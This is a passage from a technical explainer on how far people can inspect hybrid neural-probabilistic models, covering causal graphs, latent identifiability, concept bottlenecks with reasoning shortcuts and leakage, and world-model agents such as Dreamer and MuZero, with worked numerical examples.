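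A person can read everything except the image network. If a state continues into the next frame with probability 0.95, it lasts 20 frames on average. The eigenvalues of a state's matrix give its time scales, so with an eigenvalue of 0.9 a disturbance halves in about 6.6 frames. Part of the inference is readable too, because a standard message-passing algorithm combines a network's summary of each frame with the written transition rules. Lin, Hubacher and Khan (2018), in *Variational Message Passing with Structured Inference Networks*, describe such hybrids as promising because they are flexible and easy to interpret. The claim about interpretability is fair for the transition rules but not for the image network.

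The deep Markov models in *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models* (Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag, 2016) use networks for the transitions as well, so there is no longer a matrix from which to read a time scale. Only the graph remains readable. In it, each hidden state depends on the previous one, and each observation depends on the current state. The graph is still useful for designing the inference network. Once the previous hidden state is known, earlier observations add nothing about the current one, so the network needs only the previous state and the present and future observations.

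Krishnan and colleagues trained such a model on health records and used it to estimate what would have happened to patients without treatment. They report that it correctly identified how certain medications affect health. In general, such estimates depend on why doctors treated some patients and not others. If doctors mostly treat sicker patients and the hidden state misses part of the sickness, a helpful drug can look harmful.

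#### Deep structural causal models

In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its parents and its own noise. Epidemiologists and economists usually choose linear functions, and under certain conditions they can read the weights as the sizes of causal effects. Linear functions can't describe images, so *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) uses neural networks, whose weights can't be read this way.

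They tested this on handwritten digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes were brighter. The true rule, with thickness t, noise ε and the S-shaped logistic function σ, which runs from 0 to 1, was:

brightness = 64 + 191 · σ(0.5ε + 2t − 5)

A reader can see that brightness rises with thickness and stays between 64 and 255. A network trained on the digits may behave the same way, but nobody can tell this from its weights.

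Structural causal models can also answer counterfactual questions, such as how bright a particular digit would have been if its strokes had been thicker. Take a digit with thickness 2.5 and brightness 200:

1. Infer the noise from the observed values. Here ε = 1.81.
2. Set the thickness to 3.
3. Recompute the brightness with the same noise. The result is 230, while a typical digit of thickness 3 has a brightness of 204.

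Pawlowski and colleagues compared three graphs by increasing the thickness by 2 and measuring the average pixel error against the true counterfactual image.

| Graph | Counterfactual error | Lower bound on log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 41.6 | −5925 |
| Thickness and brightness affect the image | 31.8 | −5527 |
| Thickness also affects brightness (correct) | 17.6 | −5693 |

The correct graph had the smallest error, but the graph with one arrow missing had the better bound, so choosing by overall fit would have selected the wrong graph. The image network accounts for most of that bound. For brightness alone, adding the correct arrow raised the average log-likelihood from −5.19 to −4.30, so judging each factor separately gives the right answer here.

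In a second example, Pawlowski and colleagues modelled brain scans from age, sex and two brain volumes. Raising a person's age in the model slightly enlarged the fluid-filled ventricles and shrank the brain, which is plausible. Nobody can observe the counterfactual scan, but the researchers suggest a second scan some years later could stand in for a change of age. They also urge caution about using such models for consequential decisions, because black-box mechanisms add to doubts that exist even for linear ones.

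### What a reader can conclude from the graph

| Question about load → fault → alarm | Answer from the graph |
|---|---|
| If we know whether there is a fault, does load tell us more about the alarm? | No |
| Can disconnecting the alarm change the chance of a fault? | No |
| Can changing the load change how often the alarm sounds? | Possibly |
| Does a higher load make faults more likely or less likely? | Not stated |
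| How large can the effect become? | Not stated |

The third answer is only "possibly" because a network can ignore one of its inputs. The neural causal models in *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) use one network per variable. The graph fixes which inputs each network receives and which sources of noise are independent, and training determines the rest.

Training on observations alone doesn't determine the effects of interventions. Xia and colleagues prove that for almost every true causal model, some neural model matches all the observational data but gets interventions wrong. If the factory records only alarms and faults, a model with the arrow reversed, alarm → fault, can fit the records as well as the correct one. In the reversed model, alarms occur on 5.85% of shifts, and faults occur on 15.4% of shifts with an alarm and 0.1% of shifts without one. The model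 therefore predicts that disconnecting the alarm would cut the fault rate from 1% to 0.1%. An engineer who looks at the graph will notice the backwards arrow at once, but would get no such warning from one large network trained on the same records.

If the graph is correct and no hidden factor affects two of its variables, enough observational data determine the effect of every intervention, but with hidden common causes the data may not be sufficient. Suppose crews add extra oil on 40% of shifts, 2% of those shifts have a fault, and unrecorded worries about the machine influence both the oiling and the faults. Shifts with both extra oil and a fault make up 0.8% of all shifts. Any share of the other 60% might have had a fault with extra oil, so the fault rate with extra oil on every shift could be anywhere from 0.8% to 60.8%.

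Xia and colleagues turn this into a test. They train two neural models that both fit the data, one to make the effect as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If the two effects match, the data and the graph determine the effect. With perfect optimization the test is always right, but in practice developers have to choose how small a gap counts as a match.

### Identical experiments, different counterfactuals

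Even unlimited experiments leave some questions open. Suppose a switch X on a machine is set to 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the machine then makes a defective part. The only other influence is a hidden fair coin U. Two mechanisms fit the graph X → Y. In the first, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. In the second, Y = U, so the switch has no effect.

| | Y = X xor U | Y = U |
|---|---|---|
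| Defect rate with the switch at 0, observed or set | 50% | 50% |
| Defect rate with the switch at 1, observed or set | 50% | 50% |
| A part was defective with the switch at 0. Would it have been defective at 1? | No | Yes |

No set of records or randomized trials can distinguish the two mechanisms, yet for every part they imply different outcomes under the other setting. If some parts follow the first and the rest follow the second, the probability that the other setting would have prevented a given defect can be any number from 0 to 1. A trained network would still give an answer about whether the operator's choice caused a particular defect, but the data would not support it.

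*Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the two-model test to counterfactuals. For the switch, a perfect search would find one model in which the answer is "no" and another in which it is "yes", which would show that the question has no determinate answer.

The graph does rule out some counterfactuals. In one example, a casino guesses from a customer's mood which of three slot machines they will choose, and sets the payouts accordingly. Machine 0 pays out 40% of the time, both to customers who choose it and to customers assigned to it at random. But customers who chose machine 2 would have won on machine 0 60% of the time. The graph X → Y, with no hidden common cause, rules this out because it implies that machine 0 would pay out 40% of the time whichever machine a customer chose. Assuming no hidden common cause therefore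 has consequences that don't show up in the observed and randomized payouts.

A readable mechanism can settle more counterfactual questions. If an engineer knows that moving the switch to 1 can cause a defect but never prevent one, the equal defect rates imply that the switch never makes a difference, so Y = U. Deep structural causal models contain implicit assumptions of this kind. Pawlowski and colleagues use an invertible function for brightness, which in practice means that a digit brighter than 96% of digits with its thickness keeps that rank when the thickness changes. This matches the true rule for their digits. On real data, the answers would depend on the choice of network, and the researchers acknowledge that counterfactuals may not be unique.

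### Hidden variables without a fixed meaning

The variables discussed so far have names, and most have recorded values. When a network learns hidden variables from unlabelled data, it may be impossible to say what they stand for.

Suppose a model describes bearings with two independent hidden numbers, each with a standard Gaussian prior, and these happen to equal wear and misalignment. The model could instead use a = (wear + misalignment) / √2 and b = (wear − misalignment) / √2. These are also independent standard Gaussians, and a decoder that first converts them back to wear and misalignment produces exactly the same data. But a bearing with wear 2 and misalignment 0 now has a = b ≈ 1.41, so neither number measures wear on its own.

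The problem extends beyond Gaussians. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) show in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that it affects every deep model of this type whose prior doesn't depend on an observed variable. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) reports a 2021 proof that links posterior collapse to this lack of identifiability.

Some quantities in the mouse model stay readable when the hidden coordinates change. A linear change alters the entries of each state's matrix but not its eigenvalues, so a disturbance still halves in 6.6 frames. For the discrete states, only the numbering is ambiguous, which *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) allows for in its definition of identifiability. Renumbering is harmless if a person names the states by watching the matching clips. A deep Markov model has no such matrix, and its hidden states are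 continuous.

#### A test with 12,000 models

A representation is disentangled if each hidden number follows one real factor, such as an object's size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. For any prior with independent continuous variables, they construct transformations that mix all the variables together but leave the data distribution unchanged.

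They also ran experiments, training six methods on seven sets of simple images with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds each, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%.

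Computing the scores requires the true factors, which unlabelled data doesn't include. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether good settings carry over from labelled data. With the same data and measure but a new seed, the selected settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. With different data and a different measure, this fell to 54.9%. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a follow-up, adds that the measures don't always agree.

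These methods are old and the images are simple, but the proof doesn't depend on either. The result for random seeds matters most to an inspector, because the names people gave to a model's hidden numbers may no longer apply after developers retrain it with a new seed.

#### Conditions that restore a meaning

Khemakhem and colleagues recover the hidden variables with an additional observed variable, such as a class label or the time. The hidden variables must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently varied ways. The decoder must also give different hidden states different noise-free outputs.

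The bearing example shows why this works. Suppose that wear and misalignment both have variance 1 in one plant, but wear has variance 4 in another. In the second plant, the rotated numbers a and b have a correlation of 0.6, which violates the model's assumption that the hidden variables are independent. If the plants differed only in average wear, a and b would stay independent and the ambiguity would remain. Even when the ambiguity is resolved, the hidden variables can come in any order and on a distorted scale, so a person still has to find out which one is wear.

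Recent work looks for other conditions:

- *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) relies on anchor features, observed variables that each depend on only one hidden factor.
- *Beyond ICA* (2026) requires a hidden distribution without symmetry, so that no rotation, stretch or shift maps it onto itself. A standard Gaussian fails this condition.
- Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, prove that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere when the hidden distribution is flexible. But the ambiguity shrinks like exp(−c · (log m)²) as the number m of observed variables grows. If c were 0.5, this factor would be 0.07 for ten variables and 0.000025 for a hundred.

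Cui and Xu's result is the most reassuring for models with many sensors, because it allows accurate estimates without exact identifiability. The anchor condition is probably the easiest for an engineer to judge, since it depends on whether a particular sensor responds to wear and nothing else. With such a sensor, people also know what to call the variable.

### Inspecting one conditional at a time

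An inspector can start by testing the independences that the graph implies. In the factory example, the graph implies that the alarm sounds equally often for faults at low and high load. Suppose repair records show 200 confirmed faults at each load, and the alarm sounded for 180 of those at low load and 150 of those at high load. The gap of 15 percentage points is about four standard errors, so an arrow from load to alarm is probably missing. The test has to use real records, because data simulated from the model satisfy its independences automatically. It also needs recorded values of the fault, and it can't detect a reversed arrow between load and fault, because reversing that arrow doesn't change the implied independence.

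The next check is to plot each network's output over its input range. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after an alarm exceeds 0.25 whenever the network's fault probability is above 1.8%. If the network takes load and temperature, the inspector can draw the 1.8% line on a map of the two inputs and see what the machine will do after an alarm at any load and temperature. A grid with 100 values per input needs 10,000 evaluations for two inputs, but a trillion for six.

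A grid can also miss a narrow spike between its points. To rule out such a spike, a program can compute bounds by passing the whole input range through the network and tracking the lowest and highest value each unit could take. The bounds are guaranteed to hold but are often loose. If two units always have equal values between 0 and 1, their difference is 0, but the program only concludes that it lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes more computation.

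The inspector can also replace the network with a simple function and compare the results. Using a constant fault rate of 1% instead of the network's 0.5% and 2.5% lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.003 nats per shift, if the network's rates are correct. But the posterior after an alarm becomes 15.4% at every load, so the machine no longer stops after alarms at high load, which changes the action for 30% of all alarms. The comparison should therefore include actions as well as fit. If a short formula preserves both, the developers can replace the network with it.

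### Many small networks or one large one

The case for many small networks is strongest when every variable is recorded. The log-likelihood is then a sum with one term per variable, so developers can train, test and replace each network separately. If a new alarm circuit changes the alarm probabilities, for example, the network for faults stays valid. Testing twenty networks with two inputs each on a grid of 100 values per input takes 200,000 evaluations, while the same grid for one network with 21 inputs would be too large to evaluate.

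Small errors can still compound, as they can with a surrogate. If a posterior combines evidence from many conditionals, thirteen likelihood ratios that are each 5% too high are enough to raise a fault probability from 0.154 to above the 0.25 threshold, although each network might pass inspection on its own. The inspector therefore also needs to test the posterior and the action.

The advantage also disappears for some variables. A network that produces a video frame is large even if it has few inputs, and no one can plot its output for every pixel. When variables are hidden, developers usually train all the networks together with an encoder, so an error in one can change what the others learn. An inspector can then plot a conditional accurately without knowing what the variable on the horizontal axis represents.

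## Perception networks that feed a readable model

The factory's model can use a yes-or-no signal from an alarm circuit directly, but a camera produces a million pixels, and nobody can write down the probability of a fault for every possible image. Developers therefore often train a network to turn the image into a few named variables, such as "smoke" or "leak", and use those as inputs to a readable model. That model's reasoning can be flawless even if the variables don't mean what their names suggest.

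### Three designs

DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, combines a network with logical rules. For an input x, the network gives a probability to each combination c of the named variables. The rules determine which label y follows from each combination, and the program adds up the probabilities:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x)

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network puts the probability of a red light at 0.9 and of a pedestrian at 0.2, and treats them as independent. The car should stop with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, which anyone can check. But developers usually train such systems only on the final labels, here "stop" and "go", because labelling every variable in every image is expensive. The network therefore gets no direct training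 on what a red light looks like.

A concept bottleneck model learns the second stage too, instead of using a rule written by a person. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes an encoder that predicts a set of concepts from the input and a classifier that predicts the label from those concepts. The training data include human annotations of the concepts, which helps the concept names match what the encoder detects.

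An active-inference agent uses a generative model to infer the state of its surroundings and to choose actions that should lead to the observations it prefers. *Training a neural network to transform continuous into discrete observations*, a tutorial for the Python library pymdp, gives a small example with a neural encoder. The agent moves along a line of five positions and receives two noisy numbers at each. Written tables describe how each move changes the position. The encoder learns to sort the numbers into five categories that fit these tables, without seeing the true positions. Training raised the accuracy of the inferred positions from 49% to 96%.

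The tutorial computes this accuracy by trying all 120 ways of matching categories to positions and keeping the best, so an encoder with scrambled category names would score just as well. The written tables probably fix the names, because any renumbering would change what "forward" and "back" do, but the score doesn't test this. The agent also reached its goal at the end of the line, but an agent that always moved forward would have reached it too.

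### Right answers from wrong readings

Suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two digits, which is 1 when they differ. A network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right.

| Images | Correct label | Swapped reading | Label from the swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
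| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

This is a reasoning shortcut because the system predicts the labels accurately and satisfies its rules, but the network assigns the wrong meanings to the variables. More data cannot help because the table already covers every case.

Shortcuts do harm when developers reuse the network's variables in a different task. A car whose network reports pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should, because it has to stop for both. If developers put the same network in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians in an emergency.

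#### When the labels fix the meanings

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows how to count the possible readings. If n combinations of the variables lead to the same label, an unrestricted network can read each of them as any of the n, which gives n^n possibilities for that label. Multiplying over the labels gives 2² × 2² = 16 for the two images, and 15 of these are shortcuts. For the rules of a real driving dataset, the total is about 10^903.

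If the count is 1 and a DeepProbLog system fits the labels perfectly, its variables must have the right meanings. This assumes that each image determines the values of its variables and that those values determine the label. The count depends on the rules, the combinations of values that occur in training, the training objective and the functions that the network can represent.

Restricting the network is often the easiest of these changes. If one network reads each image separately, the only shortcut left for XOR is swapping 0 and 1. If the label is the sum instead, the swap fails too, because two 0s would add up to 2. In general, such a network has no shortcut if the training data include a pair of equal values for every value, and each of these pairs has a different label. However, nearly perfect label predictions are weaker evidence that the network reads the images correctly. Marconato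 and colleagues report a bound under which, with two images, the share of misread images can grow as the square root of the label error. Up to a constant factor, 1% wrong labels is therefore compatible with 10% misread digits.

#### How often shortcuts occur

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained models with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and logic tensor networks. The last two methods penalize a network for breaking the rules. The training data included every combination of values. They trained until they had 30 models per method that fitted the labels almost perfectly, then counted how many had learned a shortcut.

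| Task and network | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of three bits, read together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits, read together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, each value read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Separate reading is enough for three bits, because swapping all three changes the XOR.

Networks that predicted sums correctly could still misread the digits when the training data omitted some combinations. In another test, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and no pair mixed even and odd digits. A network could read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 and still get the right sum for every pair of even digits it saw. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed and false detections, was between 85 and 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits.

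In theory, labelling the 4s and 9s solves this problem if training finds the best possible solution. Once the network reads 4 correctly, the sum 4 + 6 = 10 fixes the 6, and the other digits follow in the same way. But training may not find that solution. These labels alone left the digit score at 0.1 for DeepProbLog, 21.5 for semantic loss and 0.2 for logic tensor networks. Adding a penalty that encourages the network to use all ten digits raised the scores to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6.

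Adding a second task can work better than providing labels. All three methods scored about 0 on the digits when they had only three pairs of digits to add, but at least 98 when they also had to predict the products.

The driving dataset has 21 named variables, such as "red light" and "road clear". DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the variables. Training with labels for the variables raised the variable score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Developers who compared the two systems only by action score would therefore choose the one with the worse explanations.

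### Extra information under a familiar name

An accurate named variable can still mislead. Suppose the factory's camera network reports smoke as a probability. When there is smoke, it outputs 0.9 if the load is high and 0.8 if the load is low. Rounding the output always gives the right answer about smoke, but a classifier that uses the unrounded value can learn that anything above 0.85 means smoke at high load, and stop the machine only then. An operator who reads "smoke: yes" can't tell whether the machine will stop.

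Concept leakage occurs when a variable carries information beyond what its name describes and a later stage uses that extra information. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the variable "young" because the name helps it predict that a person is male.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two measures to compare leakage in four designs, each trained once on discovered concepts, which nobody specified in advance. The first is how much more information a concept's prediction gives about the label than its true value does. The second is how much more information the predictions for two concepts give about each other than their true values do. Both are averages, and both are zero if there is no leakage.

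| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (a vector for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design looks best only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concepts leak almost nothing, but they also don't explain the label. Each design was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

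*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses another measure of leakage, which is how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible with the true concepts. If knowing whether there is smoke allows at most 80% correct decisions and the model gets 90% right, the extra 10 points must come from other information. A score of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because errors in reading the concepts can cancel the gain.

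Rounding each concept to yes or no before it reaches the classifier removes the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc restriction. Rounding also would not stop a network from switching "young" on for one team. Some designs also give the classifier a direct path around the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), closing that path can greatly reduce accuracy. An assessor can use the size of that loss to estimate how much of the system's performance the named variables fail to explain.

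### Predicting the image back

The designs so far pass information in one direction, from image to variables to label. A generative model can also check the variables by predicting the image from them.

If a second network makes the predictions, the check is weak. It rules out readings that merge different digits, which reduces the 16 possibilities for the two images to 4. The 0/1 swap remains possible because the second network can learn to draw a 1 whenever the variable is 0. A drawing program written by hand cannot adapt in this way. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) also discusses the limits of this check.

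*Learning Object Representations Through Amortized Inference over Probabilistic Programs* (Silva, Oliveira and Pereira, 2026) uses such a fixed program to generate scenes. A network divides the image into slots, one per object, and proposes the properties of each object. Sequential Monte Carlo then weights the proposals by how well they fit the scene program and the image. The network learns by inference compilation, which *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2016) introduced and tried on the distorted text in Captchas. Baydin and colleagues later used the same method with the particle simulator Sherpa.

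Silva and colleagues report results competitive with the best fully neural systems after several times fewer training steps. They argue that a fixed program leaves the network fewer representations to search through. However, this reduces work only in training, and the check adds work for every image. A perception network alone needs one pass per image, while a program that compares the scene with the image after adding each object makes 500 comparisons for 100 candidate scenes of five objects each.

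As with the factory's proposals, the weights cannot correct for a reading that was never drawn. If an image shows a 1 but the network proposes a 1 only 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 draws include no 1, in which case the program reports a 0.

Someone also has to write a program to draw the scene. *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding* (2023) describes a system that adjusts the positions of objects until the rendered scene matches the image. This is practical for objects with known shapes, but much harder for smoke in a dusty factory. If the program draws smoke and steam identically, the system cannot tell them apart by comparing images.

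### Testing the named variables

The most direct test is to label a sample of the variables by hand and compare the labels with the network's readings. One clear image of each digit is enough to expose a consistent 0/1 swap. Checking for occasional errors takes a larger sample. If 300 random readings are all correct, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Each value should be sampled separately, because some are rare. The driving dataset lists only 163 annotations of a person, so 300 random images would include only two or three of them. The assessor should also compare the names directly, without first looking for the best match, which the tutorial does.

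Next, the assessor can correct one variable and watch the output. In the XOR system with swapped digits, images of 0 and 1 produce the reading 1, 0 and the correct label, 1. Correcting only the first variable changes the reading to 0, 0 and the label to 0, which is wrong. A correction that makes a right answer wrong suggests a shortcut or leakage, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that interventions on leaky models can reduce their accuracy. If the output stays the same when the variable should determine it, the system may be bypassing the variable.

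When a pedestrian is in the road, changing "red light" shouldn't affect the decision to stop, so the assessor needs an image with no pedestrian to test whether the decision depends on the light. The assessor can test the network itself by editing the image. Removing the pedestrian should change "pedestrian" and leave "red light" the same.

Testing the system on new input combinations and new rules shows whether the network's outputs keep their meanings outside the training task. The network that misclassifies even digits would fail on 2 + 5, because it classifies the 2 as a 3. The XOR system would fail if the rule were changed to AND, because it classifies two 0s as two 1s.

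Training a network to give its variables the right meanings can take far more labels than checking those meanings. The driving dataset has 16,000 training images with 21 labelled variables each, or about 336,000 labels, and the score for the variables still reached only about 60, partly because some of the labels were poor. The number of labels needed depends on the rules and on which combinations occur in training, so there is no general figure. Marconato and colleagues still list finding effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling as an open problem.

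## Policies that act without consulting the world model

In the factory, a written rule stops the machine when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.25, a threshold derived from the costs. If a shutdown cost half as much, the threshold would fall to 0.125, and the machine would stop after an alarm because the posterior of 0.154 would exceed it. Anyone who knows the costs can predict this change. A policy network trained with the old costs would still let the machine run after an alarm until someone retrained the network.

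The rule is easy to compute because the factory makes one decision with two options. An agent that acts many times has to compare sequences of actions, and with four options per step there are about a million ten-step sequences. A planner searches some of these each time it acts, using a world model to predict each action's result and reward. Developers can save that search time by training a policy in advance, and some agents then use the world model's predictions only during training.

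### Training a policy inside the model

The Dreamer agents work this way. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, which consists of a world model, a policy called the actor, and a critic that estimates future reward. All three are neural networks, and they learn together:

1. The world model learns from recorded experience to predict the next state and the reward after each action. A state is a list of numbers that summarizes what the agent has observed.
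2. Starting from a recorded state, the actor picks an action and the world model predicts the result. They continue in turn for 16 steps.
3. The critic estimates the rewards that would follow the last step.
4. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate.

In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples each action from the actor "without lookahead planning". The world model still converts every new image into a state for the actor, but nothing predicts where the action will lead. Editing the reward predictor of a trained DreamerV3, without further training, would not change the agent's behaviour.

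Reading the world model would not fully explain the policy's training either. In DreamerV3, the world model predicts rewards for 16 imagined steps, and a critic estimates the rewards after that. Each reward is multiplied by 0.997 for every step into the future, so if rewards arrive steadily, about 95% of their total weight falls after those 16 steps and comes from the critic's estimate.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without practising in the game. It first learns a world model from the videos, then learns to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improves its policy on imagined trajectories while the world model stays frozen. The agent found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%, compared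 with 11% for an imitation agent built on a vision-language model.

The accuracy of the world model limits how good a policy trained inside it can be. When a person tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, 14 worked as they do in Minecraft, more than in any competing model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change when they shouldn't. A policy trained on such trajectories can learn behavior suited to the model's errors, and correcting the model later doesn't remove that behavior from the policy.

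### Searching before each move

AlphaZero, a program for Go, chess and shogi, also has a policy network but searches before every move. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator of the game's rules. Its successor, MuZero, learns a model and searches with that instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play without being given the rules.

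Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not examined. A network then estimates who will win from there, and the program updates the average value of every move along the path. A move looks promising if its average value is high, or if the policy network gives it a high probability and few simulations have tried it. After 800 simulations, the program chooses a move based on how often it tried each one. Training then adjusts the policy network to predict the outcome of the search, so the network gradually learns to produce in one pass what the search found in 800 simulations.

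How much the search still adds depends on the game. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the search's contribution for AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. They used the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, policy network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
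| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone is almost as strong as a program that beat a professional champion. But it is rated 2,130 points below the same network with search. If the rating scale holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win fewer than one in 100,000 games between the two.

In Atari games the difference was much smaller. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's policy network performed well by itself and that more search helped only slightly, with no further gain beyond about 100 simulations. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that, among the environments it tested with MuZero, only a small version of Go and Acrobot, a swinging-pendulum task, benefited strongly from search after training. Chess networks can also be strong without search. *Tracing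 the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a policy network from the Leela Chess Zero project as grandmaster-level by itself. However, in the paper's own match against a person, the network played only five games, winning them all, and its opponent was rated above 2100, well below grandmaster level.

*On the role of planning* suggests that developers could save computation by dropping search after training. That is reasonable if only the score matters. But anyone who predicts the agent's actions from its model relies on search to connect the two, even though removing it may hardly change a benchmark score.

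Search alone doesn't make an agent transparent. MuZero's hidden states can represent anything that helps predict rewards, values and good moves, so a person cannot look up a fact in them. The model also seems to depend on the policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested search in the learned model without the policy network's guidance, and the search failed completely in the games Lunar Lander and Breakout. One explanation the paper offers is that the policy keeps the search away from situations where the model is inaccurate.

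### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, which is worth 10 per trip, or route B, which is worth 6. Its policy has learned to take A. Its readable world model then learns that A is blocked on 90% of trips. A blocked trip is worth nothing, so A is now worth an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 per trip. A planner using the world model would switch to B on the next trip. The policy continues to take A and averages 5 less per trip than it would on B.

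A person who reads the updated model will predict B. The prediction is correct for the planner and wrong for the policy, although both robots contain the same model and behaved identically before the blockage.

| Probability that A is blocked | Value of A | Planner | Policy | Average loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | A | A | 0 |
| 30% | 7 | A | A | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | B | A | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | B | A | 5 |

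Changes that leave A blocked less than 40% of the time do not reveal the difference. Someone who raised the probability of a blockage to 30% would see the robot take A, as the model implies, and might wrongly conclude that it plans.

The example assumes that the policy cannot observe the blockage. If its camera shows a "road closed" sign and its training included such signs, it may well choose B. Retraining does not require real trips, because a Dreamer-style agent can train on trips simulated in the updated model. But somebody has to start that training, and until it has progressed far enough, the updated model is not a reliable guide to what the robot will do.

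### Planning as inference

The stale policy has the same problem as the network that still returned 16.0% for disease B after the physician corrected the cough model. The match is exact if we treat planning as a form of inference. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) starts from a known method that adds a yes-or-no variable to the model, meaning "this step was optimal". The probability of "yes" grows with the exponential of the reward. The program assumes that the answer was "yes" and computes the posterior over actions.

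Before the blockage, with no initial preference for either route, the robot's odds of A against B are e^10 to e^6, which gives A a posterior probability of 98.2%.

After the blockage, applying Bayes' rule directly gives route A a weight of 0.9 × e^0 + 0.1 × e^10 = 2,204 and route B a weight of e^6 = 403, so A still has a probability of 85%. This happens because the calculation assumes that the trip went well, which implies that the road was probably open, even though choosing A does not open the road. Tschantz and colleagues use an approximation that keeps the model's own probabilities for what happens after each action. The best distribution over actions then depends on the average reward, which gives odds of e^1 to e^6 and a probability of 0.7% for A. An inspector who finds "planning as inference" in a system's documentation should check which of these two calculations the software performs.

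A policy is an inference network for this problem, with the state as its data and the action as its hidden variable. An iterative planner instead computes its answer separately for each state. It draws candidate sequences of actions, scores them with the model, shifts its distribution towards the better ones and repeats. It then takes the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again at the next step. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), a thesis by Millidge, classifies reinforcement-learning algorithms by this distinction and by whether they optimize a fixed sequence of actions or a rule for choosing them.

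#### Letting the policy start the search

Tschantz and colleagues combine the two methods. The policy supplies the planner's starting distribution, and the planner refines it with the model, much as semi-amortized inference refines an encoder's answer. They tested this on a task in which a point had to reach a goal through a small hole in a wall. Early in training, the policy was uncertain and the planner largely determined the action. By the end of training, planning made almost no difference to the result. On a simulated running task, the combination did better than the policy or the planner alone. However, the planner used for comparison performed worse than in earlier studies, probably because its networks were smaller.

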